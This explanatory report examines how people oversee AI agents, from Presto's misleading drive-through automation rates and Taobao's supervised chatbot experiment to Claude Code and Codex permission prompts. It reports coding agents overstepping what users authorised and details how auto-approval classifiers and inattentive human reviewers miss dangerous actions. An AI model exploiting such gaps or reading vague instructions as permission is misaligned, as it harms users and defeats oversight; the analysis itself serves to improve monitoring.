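| 95–99% of orders completed automatically | January 2022 to January 2023 | Restaurant staff | Its largest customer, using Hi Auto's technology |
| More than 95% without intervention | January 2023 | Restaurant staff | Presto Voice in general |
| Over 70% needed a human agent | November 2023 | Off-site workers | A few test sites, as Presto explained a month later |
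| 100% needed a human agent | December 2023 | Off-site workers | Most sites using Presto's own technology |
| 85% without intervention | December 2023 | Restaurant staff | All sites using Presto's own technology |

Presto did not verify the rates Hi Auto gave it, and its executives knew that people also supported Hi Auto's system to some extent. The November disclosure was also incomplete, because it implied that the software handled nearly 30% of orders on its own, when in most restaurants it handled none without human help.

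A restaurant manager can use the 85% rate in the last row to see how often a drive-through order will pull an employee away from other work. But the rate does not measure how much of the work the software can do. Even at the test sites, if the 85% applied there too, only between 15% and 30% of orders could have involved no person at all.

In October 2022 a Presto executive warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was giving investors a figure above 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans". Presto did not explain its reliance on these workers until the last three months of 2023, after it learned of the investigation.

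### What the SEC found and what Presto conceded

The SEC found that Presto had made false and misleading statements to investors about what its system could do, how often people intervened and who owned the technology. It also found that Presto had no proper process for checking the accuracy of its filings. A company can violate the main provision the SEC applied, section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, through negligence, without intent to deceive. The SEC nevertheless wrote that Presto had understood that its terms were likely to mislead.

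Presto agreed to an order to stop such violations without admitting or denying the findings. In its summary of the case, the SEC says it imposed no fine because of Presto's cooperation and efforts to put things right (SEC, 2025). No court tested the findings, but the most important numbers do not depend on them, because Presto itself had disclosed the 100%, 70% and 85% figures in its filings of late 2023.

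The case concerned what investors believed, not whether orders were accurate. Presto's software and its workers may have produced accurate orders together. In January 2022 one executive wrote that accuracy could reach 95% or more with people involved. A high accuracy figure therefore isn't evidence of automation. In 2026, when the Dairy Queen chain was expanding its use of Presto's system, a company spokesperson said the system could accurately process about 90% of orders, according to Fox News' *Dairy Queen's new drive-thrus without humans spark backlash by frustrated customers*. That figure doesn't show how many orders a person helps with.

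### Four rates from the same calls

An automation rate depends on which conversations are included in the total and which of them count as automated. The table applies different definitions to 2,000 Duplex calls, using the rates Google confirmed in 2019. People begin 500 of the calls and the machine begins 1,500, of which operators join 225. The last row also assumes that 200 of the calls with no operator, a made-up figure, end without what the user wanted.

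| What counts as automated | Calls | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls begun by the machine that no operator joins, leaving out calls begun by people | 1,275 of 1,500 | 85% |
| Calls begun by the machine | 1,500 of 2,000 | 75% |
| Calls with no operator at any point | 1,275 of 2,000 | 64% |
| Calls with no operator in which the user gets what they wanted | 1,075 of 2,000 | 54% |

If a supervisor also listened to every call, the share with no human work would be zero, as it was for Evorus. People might still do less work in total, as they might have at Presto if each off-site worker served several restaurants. An automation rate measures how many conversations involve a person, but not how much time people spend on them.

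The automation rate also depends on whether a company counts calls or bookings. At a demonstration in June 2018, a reporter playing a restaurant host asked not to be recorded. Duplex replied that it would arrange a call on an unrecorded line, and within minutes a human operator called back and completed the booking. A company could report a 50% automation rate for this exchange if it counted calls, since one of the two was automated, but 0% if it counted bookings.

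Counting unresolved conversations as automated also gives a company an incentive to have the system hang up instead of calling an operator, since that raises its automation rate. Leaving them out of the total hides the system's failures. They should be included in the total but not counted as automated successes. Some need a separate category because they give the user a useful answer. When the Times tried Duplex, for example, several restaurants refused all reservations for fewer than ten people.

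Companies usually measure their own rates, and outsiders may not be able to observe all the work. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* reports that mystery shoppers at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's found that AI completed 40% of orders without an employee stepping in, double the previous year's share. This is better evidence than a supplier's claim, but a shopper at the speaker cannot tell whether a worker in another country is typing the order. The 40% is also not directly comparable with the success rates of about 98% reported for Hi Auto. Keefner (2026), in *Conversational AI Drive-Thru*, warns readers not to mistake those rates for the share of orders completed without human help.

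Logs that record every takeover, like those from the field experiment at Taobao, give a more reliable figure. To measure the labour saved, a company would also need the total hours its workers and contractors spend per 1,000 resolved conversations, including time spent listening without stepping in. None of the rates that Google and Presto published can be converted into hours per 1,000 resolved conversations.

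## A field experiment on supervised customer service at Taobao

In August 2024, Alibaba tested a customer-service agent on its shopping site Taobao, with a worker responsible for supervising each chat. The company logged every takeover, and workers took over about 65% of the chats. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that customers rated the agent's chats lower than chats of the same kind that people handled from the start. Four of the five researchers work at universities and one works for Alibaba.

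### The agent and its two monitors

Customers who needed help on Taobao first dealt with a chatbot that followed fixed rules. If it could not solve the problem, they went to one of about 38,000 remote workers, who followed written procedures and handled about three chats at once.

The new agent took over some of these chats, but only on standardised issues. More than half were about payments. A language model worked out the problem from the customer's order and earlier messages, asked questions where necessary and applied the written procedures.

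The paper's appendix describes two programs that monitored each chat. One looked for wording that suggested frustration or other negative feelings. The other checked whether the customer's request had changed or moved outside the issues the agent could handle. When either program detected a higher risk of failure, the system handed the chat to the supervising worker, who had to finish it. Workers could also watch the agent's chats on a separate screen and take over whenever they expected trouble.

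Wang and colleagues do not report the programs' thresholds or how many failures the programs missed. Both programs responded to trouble after it appeared in the conversation, rather than predicting it as AT&T's failure predictor did.

In one chat, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A worker then took over, found that the customer's refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

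### How Alibaba ran the test

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise the agent while they continued to handle other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats alone. Neither group had the agent in the first two weeks of August. The first group supervised it from 15 to 31 August, and Alibaba began giving it to all its workers on 1 September.

The 647 workers handled or supervised 680,676 chats that month, of which 39,432 (5.8%) were suitable for the agent. Taobao's system labelled suitable chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same kind of chat across groups. Supervision was a small part of the first group's job. Its workers supervised 11,507 of the agent's chats, or about 38 each over 17 days.

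To estimate each effect, the researchers compared how much the two groups' results changed. Suppose the average rating of suitable chats fell from 3.5 to 3.2 among the supervisors and rose from 3.5 to 3.6 among the other workers. The estimated effect would be −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4. This comparison removes lasting differences between workers and changes that affected everybody, such as a busy week of sales.

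### Faster chats and lower ratings

Customers could rate each chat from 1 to 5, and they rated 17% of chats. The researchers also counted repeat contacts, in which a customer came back about the same issue within seven days. Repeat contacts followed 43% of chats. In the table, an asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Chats | Share of all chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
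|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −3% | +0.3 points* | +0.055* |
| Suitable for the agent | 5.8% | −15% | +2.3 points* | −0.412 |
| Handled only by workers | 94.2% | −2% | +0.2 points* | +0.091 |

The fall in ratings on suitable chats is well established, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.64 points. The effect on repeat contacts is less certain, with an interval from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a rise of about 5.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent made no material difference to whether customers' problems were solved, but when they analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise in repeat contacts of 2.5 percentage points. The agent may therefore have left somewhat more problems unsolved.

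Ratings improved on the chats that supervisors handled alone. Wang and colleagues think the agent freed some of the supervisors' attention. Supervisors switched away from their own chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to something else, against an average of 213 seconds. That change is small, so the explanation is less certain than the improvement in ratings. Pay may also have mattered, because workers earned a quality bonus on their own chats, while Alibaba paid for suitable chats by number alone. Workers therefore had more to gain from giving spare attention to their own chats.

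These figures do not show how many hours of labour the agent saved. Duration measures how long a chat stayed open, not how long a worker spent on it, and the paper does not report working time separately for the agent's chats. Supervisors had as many chats open at once as other workers did. The agent finished about 35% of its chats without a takeover, or about 2% of all chats. If only unsupervised chats count as automated, the automation rate was zero, because each of the agent's chats had a supervisor.

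### Who took over and what followed

To study the takeovers, the researchers paired 11,069 of the agent's 11,507 chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled alone. They matched the chats on topic, the customer's history, the worker's record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from the matched workers' chats, and asterisks mean the same as before.

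| Who took over and why | Agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, after a program detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.007* |
| Worker, after a program detected frustration | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker, unprompted | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.524 |
| Nobody | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.858 |

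The paper reports the last fall in duration as 64.6%, but that is a change of −0.646 in the logarithm of duration, which equals a 48% fall.

When a person took over a chat for technical reasons, ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as when a person handled the whole chat, but the chat lasted a fifth longer. On the logarithmic scale, the extra time in all three kinds of takeover cancelled more than half of the time the automated agent saved when it worked alone.

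Ratings were the agent's weakest result for customers, and roughly two-thirds of the overall fall came from chats that nobody took over. These chats looked successful in that customers came back about as often as after a human chat, but their ratings were 0.858 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agent communicated rather than to unsolved problems.

Some of these chats may also have been undetected failures. The sentiment program can detect little if a disappointed customer types nothing angry, and a customer who gives up will not contact Taobao again. The paper does not report a human review of a random sample of these 3,874 chats, which could have distinguished poor manners from wrong answers.

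Workers took over much more often on some topics than on others. The agent finished about 46% of payment chats alone, but only about 8% of after-sales chats. If the topic was clear from the start, Alibaba could have avoided many takeovers by sending after-sales chats straight to people.

### Random assignment and matched comparisons

Random assignment supports the average effects on suitable chats and on the workers' own chats. It does not support the comparisons between types of takeover in the same way, because Alibaba did not randomize which chats a person took over, or when. The type of takeover depended on what happened during the chat, but the researchers could match chats only on what was known at the start.

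A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10% of customers become angry whoever serves them and rate the chat 2, while the rest rate it 4. Human chats matched only on their opening then average 3.8. If the agent does no harm, the chats it hands over for frustration still average 2, which looks like a fall of 1.8 points. The other chats average 4, an apparent gain of 0.2. Across all chats the two differences cancel out, since 0.1 × (−1.8) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.

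At Taobao they did not cancel out, and the randomised comparison shows a real fall of 0.412 points. But the 0.928-point fall after frustration probably partly reflects customers who would have been unhappy with a person too. The 0.858-point fall without a takeover could be too small, because the programs had detected no sign of trouble in those chats, and a person handling the same ones might have earned better ratings than the matched partners did.

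Workers who stepped in unprompted may also have chosen chats they thought they could save. Their customers came back less often than customers whose frustration had triggered the takeover, and that difference is too large to be chance. The difference in ratings, about 0.4 points, is less certain because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine if the two estimates are independent.

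### Why late takeovers went badly

Workers took over later when the reason was customer frustration. The agent had by then handled an average of 57% of the exchanges in the chat, compared with 35% when the problem was technical and 40% when the worker stepped in unprompted. These averages imply that frustrated customers had been through about seven exchanges with the agent, compared with three or four in the other two groups. Their negative feeling had built up by the time a worker took over, while in the earlier takeovers it was still moderate.

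Workers also put less effort into these chats after taking over. Wang and colleagues counted the workers' messages and had a language model grade the content. Two research assistants graded 500 of the chats without seeing the model's grades, and their grades matched the model's in 92–95% of cases.

| After the takeover | Technical problem | Worker unprompted | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
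| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Seeking information (1–3) | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Offering solutions (1–3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 57% | 44% |

Workers sent about 11% fewer messages to frustrated customers and were much less likely to take the initiative, for example by explaining a problem or following it up without being asked. Their empathy scores were similar in all three groups, so they were no less polite. The difference in reply time between the frustration and technical groups is too small to be sure of.

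Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers had given up. They refer to learned helplessness, a psychological theory that people stop trying once they expect nothing they do will help. A worker who joins a long, angry chat may decide it can't be fixed and turn to another chat on the screen. Alibaba's pay rules would have encouraged this, because workers earned no bonus for a better rating on the agent's chat.

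The researchers did not ask workers what they expected, and other explanations are possible. After seven exchanges, the customer may already have given the information the worker needs, so the worker has less to ask. An angry customer may also answer curtly or leave before the worker can propose anything. Pay alone cannot explain the pattern, because the same pay rule covered all three kinds of takeover.

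Many late takeovers still solved the problem. If suitable chats had the same 43% repeat-contact rate as all chats, roughly half the customers in the frustration group did not come back, compared with about 60% after an unprompted takeover. Alibaba could test how much an earlier takeover would help by making the sentiment program more sensitive in a random half of chats, but it would also have to count the extra false alarms.

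Other research also suggests that a failed first attempt is hard to repair. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas on human agents who had AI help during chats. In Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, replies were faster and customer sentiment was better in some chats, but performance was poor where the agent had to recover from an earlier service failure.

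### Specialist supervisors or mixed duties

A company with such an agent can have some workers only supervise it, or have all workers supervise it alongside their own chats, as Taobao did. Wang and colleagues expect these specialists to recognise sooner when a chat is going badly and to step in more willingly. But specialists would spend their days with customers whom the agent had already annoyed, which is exhausting. They would also stop handling chats from start to finish and could gradually lose the skills that make their help valuable.

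Workers with mixed duties keep those skills, and at Taobao they did better on their own chats. But supervision competes with their other work, so they may step in too late. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither arrangement is better in every respect. The experiment tested only mixed duties, so the expected strengths of specialists have not been tested.

On Taobao's figures, mixed duties were a better choice than specialists at the scale of the test if most of the gain on the workers' own chats depended on mixing the two jobs. That gain raised the average rating across all chats by about 0.086 points (94.2% of 0.091). Specialists would have raised it by about 0.024 points (5.8% of 0.412) if they had prevented the entire fall in ratings on suitable chats. Specialists could be the better choice if the agent handled half of all chats.

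Workers may find AI easier to use when it keeps them in the conversation throughout. Earlier in 2024 Taobao had tested an assistant that drafted messages for its human agents, as *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports. According to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, one of the researchers found that the assistant relieved agents of routine writing and let them concentrate on what the customer needed. With this assistant, an agent was already following the chat when something went wrong, but every chat required an agent's attention.

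### Nubank's tests of newer agents

Taobao's agent dates from mid-2024, and later agents can do more. Some of the best evidence on them comes from Nubank, a bank with over 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes live A/B tests of five agents. All the researchers worked at Nubank, so the company was evaluating its own agents.

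The table shows changes in percentage points relative to an earlier version or a control. The self-service rate is the share of requests resolved without a person. Satisfaction is a net promoter score, based on asking customers just after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the service.

| Agent's subject | Self-service rate | Satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
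| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Overdue debt | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Explaining products | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

Only the card-delivery agent greatly reduced the need for people. Its first version could search help articles and transfer the customer, but could not take action. Later versions could track a delivery and order a new card, so the most common request no longer required a person. Gupta and colleagues do not publish the self-service rates themselves, so a gain of 29 points could mean a rise from 20% to 49% or from 60% to 89%, which would leave very different amounts of work for people.

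The comparison with human experts is also uneven. Nubank's agents hand over when a request falls outside their instructions, when they cannot find the necessary data or when they have low confidence in a reply. The human experts therefore receive many of the harder cases, which probably lowers their scores. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can usually raise satisfaction by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers, though this lowers the self-service rate. Later versions of the card-delivery agent checked for frustration and handed over early, but Gupta and colleagues do not isolate the effect of that change.

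Nubank also saved some human checking during development by using language models to judge whether new versions made particular mistakes, such as failing to verify the customer's details. The team used these judgments to drop weak versions before giving them to many customers. To build the judges for the card-delivery agent, three analysts labelled 2,130 examples. The judges' accuracy on four of the five criteria ranged from 73% to 89%. The 89% figure is weak evidence because the test set had only about 27 examples. The judge got 24 right, and always giving the more common answer would have got 21 right.

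### Klarna's partial return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported much larger savings, but outsiders have not verified them. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to CX Dive. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Fortune (2024). According to Finextra, Klarna's whole workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, mostly because it did not replace people who left, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

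In May 2025 Klarna partly changed course. Siemiatkowski said that customers should always be able to reach a person, and the company began testing a new group of remote workers who could log in much as Uber drivers do. These workers were eventually to replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna outsourced, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Siemiatkowski acknowledged that AI had cut costs but lowered quality, according to FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring*.

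Klarna kept using the assistant, which still handled two-thirds of enquiries. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025).

If 700 agents could handle two-thirds of the chats, about 350 should be enough for the remaining third, yet Klarna was still using a few thousand outsourced agents in 2025. Perhaps the chats left to people take much longer, or the outsourced agents work part-time or also do other work. Either way, automating two-thirds of the chats doesn't necessarily remove two-thirds of the human work.

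### What managers report about staffing

Surveys by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, cover many more companies and don't depend on any one company's publicity, but they record managers' reports rather than measured working time. In October 2025, 20% of 321 customer-service leaders said they had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, according to Gartner (2025). A further 55% said they had kept staffing stable while handling more customers, which implies less human work per customer.

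A year later, the share making cuts had hardly changed. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of 275 leaders in a newer Gartner survey had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Averaged across all the organisations, counting each equally, the reduction was about 3.5%. More companies were shrinking without layoffs, and 45% had frozen hiring. More than half had hired specialists to support their AI projects, so part of the work had moved rather than disappeared.

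In the same survey, 7% of leaders had rehired after earlier cuts and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Gartner (2026) had predicted in February that half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI would rehire for similar work by 2027. The survey gives that forecast some support but does not yet confirm it.

A few companies report far deeper cuts. According to CX Dive, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and he credited AI agents for the cut. Salesforce sells such agents, so it has an interest in the claim, and the headcount alone does not show how much of the cut was due to them.

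As AI agents take the simple requests, companies may also find it harder to train the people who handle the rest. Forrester, another research firm, expects AI to remove many entry-level jobs and create a smaller number of jobs monitoring and updating agents, according to TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers*. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett suggests small teams in which beginners learn difficult cases beside experienced colleagues. The cost of that training would reduce what a company saves by using agents.

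## Coding assistants and the attention of people who approve their actions

Taobao's workers supervised an agent alongside their own chats, and they put less effort into rescuing frustrated customers. Programmers also supervise coding assistants while doing other work. Assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take instructions in conversation, then edit files and run commands on the programmer's computer. A wrong command can delete a database or publish a password. By default, both products used to stop before many actions and ask for permission, which users nearly always gave. In 2026 both companies introduced a second model that can give or refuse permission in the user's place.

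### How often users say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not say how many users or requests either figure covers, so the rise may only reflect a different mix of commands.

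Users also arranged to receive fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases the request showed the command but not its effect on the files.

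An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

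Resilient Cyber interprets these figures as a deliberate change of strategy, from reviewing each action in advance to watching and stepping in. Anthropic suggests that trust builds gradually, but adds that some users may just be adjusting the settings to their taste, in the text reprinted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The interruption rate can't show which explanation is right, because it measures how often people step in, not how many bad actions they let pass. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, and so has less reason to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident programmers from the start.

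### A model that predicts consent

Anthropic's auto mode substitutes for the user's approval. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, run without a check. A language model acting as a classifier judges each riskier action before it runs. Its input is the user's messages and the assistant's commands. Anthropic leaves out the assistant's explanations because they might lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't.

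The classifier predicts whether the user has authorised a particular action, not whether it will help. Suppose a user asks the assistant to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program, and the assistant starts deleting branches on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so the classifier should block the deletion. The assistant then receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

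Users' clicks don't always reflect consent, and a model trained to reproduce them could be right 97% of the time by approving everything. Anthropic instead gave the classifier written rules about what counts as authorisation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, supports this choice. It warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, so a system shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same decision next time.

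The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reasons about whatever the quick check flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, as a service does when it raises the threshold for calling a person.

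OpenAI published figures for a similar system in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the only independent test here, in which Claude Code was given 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. The table shows all three sets of results.

| Test | Actions tested | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
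|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, its employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real cases where the assistant overstepped | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| OpenAI, invented cases of overstepping | Not published | 9.7% | Not measured |
| OpenAI, its employees' requests | Not published | Not measured | 0.9% or less |
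| Ji and colleagues, all actions that changed something | 253 | 81.0% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier evaluated | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

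Ji and colleagues say their 81.0% does not contradict Anthropic's 17% because the workloads differed. Their tasks made the user's aim clear, but not how far the assistant could go. This fits Anthropic's account of its own misses. In most of those it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. Programmers often give vague instructions, so the error rate in ordinary work depends heavily on how often those instructions lead to dangerous actions.

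In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where they needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases, so only three requests reached a person. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratio depends on the work and the settings, and that their reviewer does not guarantee security.

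Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Were the requests harmless or unread?

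Users might approve 97% of requests because nearly all of them are harmless, in which case the requests waste their time, or because the users have stopped reading them. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which is true. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses those ten and 20 others they don't want has an approval rate of 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 at random has the same rate, but will usually approve all ten dangerous requests.

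Telling them apart requires knowing how people respond to requests that are certainly dangerous. It would also help to know whether users spend longer on complicated commands and how often they later undo something they approved.

There is good evidence that most requests are harmless. OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of the actions that would have interrupted a user, and Trębacz and colleagues describe many of them as mundane. An attentive person would also have approved nearly all of the actions it approved.

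Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Anthropic cites this gap as evidence of inattention. The rejected plans show that users read some of what the assistant presents, but the gap doesn't prove that they skip the commands. A user may reject a sound plan because they would prefer a different one, whereas there is seldom a reason to refuse a routine command.

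Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a study environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

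Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The decline suggests fading attention, but Anthropic does not say whether it timed the commands at random, and testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. Fatigue also can't explain why five testers in six approved a dangerous command near the start. Some may not have understood it, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, whereas programmers working on their own code have more to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

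Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

The evidence supports both explanations. Most requests needed no human decision, and people who had answered dozens of such requests were unlikely to stop the dangerous one. Two smaller experiments found much better detection when bad requests were common. The table includes only people who had to approve every action. The last column counts actions that went beyond the user's task in Yan's study and violations of the user's instructions in Hossain's.

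| Experiment | People | Bad requests shown to each person | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1, among requests that could number 50 or more | 13.6% |
| Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

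The tasks and participants differed too much for the table to prove that rarity caused the difference. Approval did not always mean inattention. In Yan's simulated day of errands, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight although nobody had asked it to. Many may have read the request and liked the idea.

### Why people stop noticing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). When a machine takes over the routine work, people become its supervisors and lose the experience they need to intervene when it fails. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments on complacency, in which people check a system too little while other tasks compete for their attention, and automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. Both affect experts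 as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate complacency.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without a machine to rely on. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything become quicker to conclude that nothing is there. Someone answering a permission request reads text instead of searching an image, but has the same incentive to approve it and move on.

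In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) directly tested how people supervise a coding agent by having 36 participants complete Python programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty. Only some of the faults made the visible checks fail. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they typed and clicked, and physical signs such as heart rate. Participants readily spotted the faults that caused a visible failure but often missed the others, while remaining highly confident. Many had run generic checks that could not reveal the fault, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

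This matters for the growing number of people who watch an agent instead of approving each action. Someone who waits for a sign of trouble will miss a wrong action that looks successful, much as AT&T's failure predictor missed calls in which the system smoothly completed the wrong task. Some people may not be watching at all. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews before the experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

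Skill may decline as well. Another interviewee said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. The evidence from medicine is firmer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the fall. If the effect is real, relying on an automatic check makes people less able to do without it, as Bainbridge predicted.

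### When a filter makes its reviewer less attentive

An automatic filter and a human reviewer together should catch more failures than either does alone, but the filter can make the reviewer less attentive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant attempts 100 harmful actions and a person reviewing everything notices 80% of them, so 20 get through. The company then adds a filter that removes 90%, leaving 10 for the person to find. If the person stayed as attentive as before, 2 would get through. But if they notice only 40%, because harmful actions are now rarer and they trust the filter, 6 would get through.

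The filter still helps, reducing the number from 20 to six, roughly a threefold improvement. But a company that tested the filter and the reviewer separately would expect a tenfold improvement.

A weaker filter could do net harm. If it removes a share g of the failures and the person notices a share d of the rest, the share that gets through is

(1 − g) × (1 − d).

If the person catches 40% of the failures that reach them (d), the overall share missed is below the original 20% only if the filter removes more than two-thirds of all failures (g). A filter that removed 60 of every 100 failures would leave 40, and the person would miss 24 of those. The company would have been better off without the filter, since the person originally missed only 20.

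The calculation also assumes that failures that get past the filter are no harder for a person to spot than any others, but Anthropic's experiment suggests they are harder. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier missed 116 and blocked 937. Testers refused only six of the commands it missed (about 5%), compared with 137 of those it blocked (about 15%). Putting these testers behind the classifier would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the number would have fallen to about 100.

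Asking people to approve too many actions can make their supervision less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that a system that asks more often can let more dangerous actions through. This result doesn't come from a study of people, but the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment show how it could happen. Suppose a day's work includes 500 requests, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who receives all 500 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops one every two days. If a filter sends only the 40 most suspicious requests, eight of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of those, they stop more than one a day. In both cases, most dangerous actions get through unless the filter itself blocks them.

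### Attempts to restore attention

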